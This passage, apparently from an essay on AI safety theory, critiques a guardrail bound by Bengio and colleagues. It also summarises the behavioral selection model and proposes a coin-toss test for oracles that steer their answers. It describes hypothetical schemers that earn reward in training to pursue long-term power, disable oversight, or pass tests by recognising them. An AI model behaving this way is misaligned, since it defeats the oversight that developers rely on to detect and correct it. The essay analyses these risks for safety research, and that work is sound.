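Within each band, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is at most c × r, so the average over all bands is also at most c × r. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by no more than 50, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 20,000. If training could multiply the share by 100,000, the bound would rise to 1 in 10.

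The result depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect r to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

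The illustration depends heavily on the errors being independent, but a network uses the same weights for every question, so its errors can share a cause. Suppose a network's estimates of harm don't depend on whether an answer will be released or withheld. The two estimates are then always equal, so the guardrail detects no increase and approves every answer. This one simple defect produces all 10,000 errors, so 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ doesn't measure how rare it is. Whether the defect makes the predictor dangerous depends on what the approved answers let people do.

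Bengio and colleagues require training to include the guardrail's questions, so this defect would increase the loss. They also argue that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band. But r is the largest share in any band, so moving the defective predictors elsewhere does not by itself make r small. The argument also has to show that training moves predictors out of the bands where these defects are common. A well-trained predictor may be outside those bands, but then the reassurance depends on its accuracy on questions about harm as much as on the rarity of coordinated errors.

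The limit on c is the weakest step, because the theorem assumes it. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption by appealing to consequence-invariance. If no training signal depends on the effects of deployment, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. They accept that training could still favour dangerous predictors indirectly, through features such as capability and coherence, but consider a large indirect effect unlikely. An inner search might cause such an effect. If searching helps a network predict what planners will do, and networks that search are more often dangerous, training could increase the share of dangerous predictors even though no score depended on the effects of deployment.

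Nobody can compute r or c in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could refute a claim that r is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The argument also assumes that the ideal predictor, the Bayesian posterior, would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. This assumption could fail if many releases that are acceptable one at a time add up to something harmful.

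The bound is of little use for the journalist's question, since a single printed figure might start a bank run. It applies better to a plan to bring down a banking system through hundreds of separate answers, each of which would have to pass the guardrail.

### Predicting motives from selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, offers a way to predict what a trained model will pursue from what its training selected. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. The post calls a pattern a motivation if the pattern favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result. This definition is meant for predicting behaviour, and does not imply that anything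 in the network looks like a desire.

The method is to draw a diagram of what an action can cause, including the pattern's own influence after deployment, and ask which motivations would do most to keep themselves in place. Take a chatbot that developers reward whenever a depositor gives a thumbs-up. Three sorts of motivation could earn the maximum reward:

- A fitness-seeker pursues selection itself or something that closely causes it, such as the reward.
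- A schemer pursues something that it can achieve only after training, such as long-term power, and earns the reward in order to get there.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives and habits, such as reassuring anxious depositors and praising confident ones, that together earn the reward.

All three would give the same replies in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, stresses that they could behave very differently afterwards. The schemer might try to disable the company's oversight, while the kludge would probably keep reassuring and praising people.

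This case is like the plankton's. On the strong theory, each pattern has the function of winning a thumbs-up, because that is how it outlasted its rivals, but only the fitness-seeker has to aim at anything like that. So we could not tell which of the three patterns we had from the function of the chatbot's replies.

The first post therefore adds "implicit priors", which are reasons to expect some motivations over others that fit the training equally well. Fitness-seeking and scheming may be simpler to represent than a long list of habits, but habits are quicker to apply. A schemer that spends all of training earning reward may lose its other goals through disuse. Current models also tend to stay close to what they learned from text, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would earn more reward.

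Training on accuracy alone does not rule out schemers. A pattern that sought a bank run next year could survive training on archived banks by returning accurate figures until then. The post makes a similar point about process-based supervision, in which developers judge how a model works instead of what results it gets. This weakens selection for motivations that pursue those results, but it does not change how strongly training favours schemers, because they will do whatever keeps them in place.

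The post reports a counting argument that schemers are numerous, since many long-term goals would lead to scheming. Bengio and colleagues use a counting argument that points the other way: dangerous predictors are rare, since few patterns of error would sustain a harmful plan. One reader of the post objected that counting arguments are not valid unless they consider which networks training tends to find. The objection seems right, and it applies to both arguments. We learn little from counting goals if training hardly ever produces a network with long-term goals, or from counting patterns of error if one feature of a network can produce a whole pattern.

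The evidence so far concerns models trained for much more than accuracy. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that misalignment in current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Redwood considers fitness-seekers safer than classic schemers in many ways, but still substantially concerning. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that we should expect fitness-seekers because they have simple goals and need no unnecessary reasoning about means.

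The method has limits even for these systems. The follow-up post says its most important omission is the effect of a model's own reflection, which might be the main source of the model's motivations. The original post accepts that the method would not be very helpful if early accidents in training determined what came later. For example, if developers caught and penalised a model for one trick, it might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.

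### From function to behaviour

If training selected an output for a certain effect, we can reasonably expect similar outputs to have that effect in situations like those in training, even if the system has no aims. Developers who keep whichever oracles cause the most withdrawals should expect more withdrawals, whether the oracle they end up with plans anything or just returns high figures.

It is riskier to infer that the system will find new ways to produce the effect when the old ones stop working. Natural selection gave the plankton's movements the function of getting oxygen, but when the plankton are under a lamp, they don't try to find it. To justify the inference, we need evidence that the system is still learning from the effect, or that something inside it represents the effect and searches for ways to bring it about.

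We also cannot safely infer from the lack of a function that an effect will not occur. If training never selected for withdrawals, it gives us no reason to expect the oracle to sacrifice accuracy for them. That is a good reason to expect an honest figure, but a search that survived training as a by-product could still make the figure dishonest.

Developers could test for such a search with a version of the experimenter's lamp, by asking the oracle whether a bank broke its capital rules last year. Printing the answer might start a run on the bank, but it can't change what the bank did, so the warranted probability is the same whether or not anyone reads it. Suppose it is 0.4. The developers toss a coin to decide whether to print the oracle's figure or delete it, and tell the oracle which they will do. They use a coin because a newspaper's interest in a bank could be evidence of trouble.

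An oracle trained on archived records should return 0.4 in both cases. One whose developers had selected it for causing withdrawals might return 0.6 in both, out of habit. If an oracle returned 0.6 only when the developers were going to print the figure, it would be adjusting its answer to whether the answer could have an effect. It might still be following a fixed rule about printed figures. To test this, the developers could tell it that the newspaper's readers now find low figures more alarming than high ones. An oracle with a fixed rule would keep returning 0.6, while one pursuing withdrawals would switch to a low figure.

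A capable schemer might recognise the test and return 0.4 throughout. An oracle with no interest in depositors would give the same result, so the developers would need evidence from inside the network to tell the two apart.
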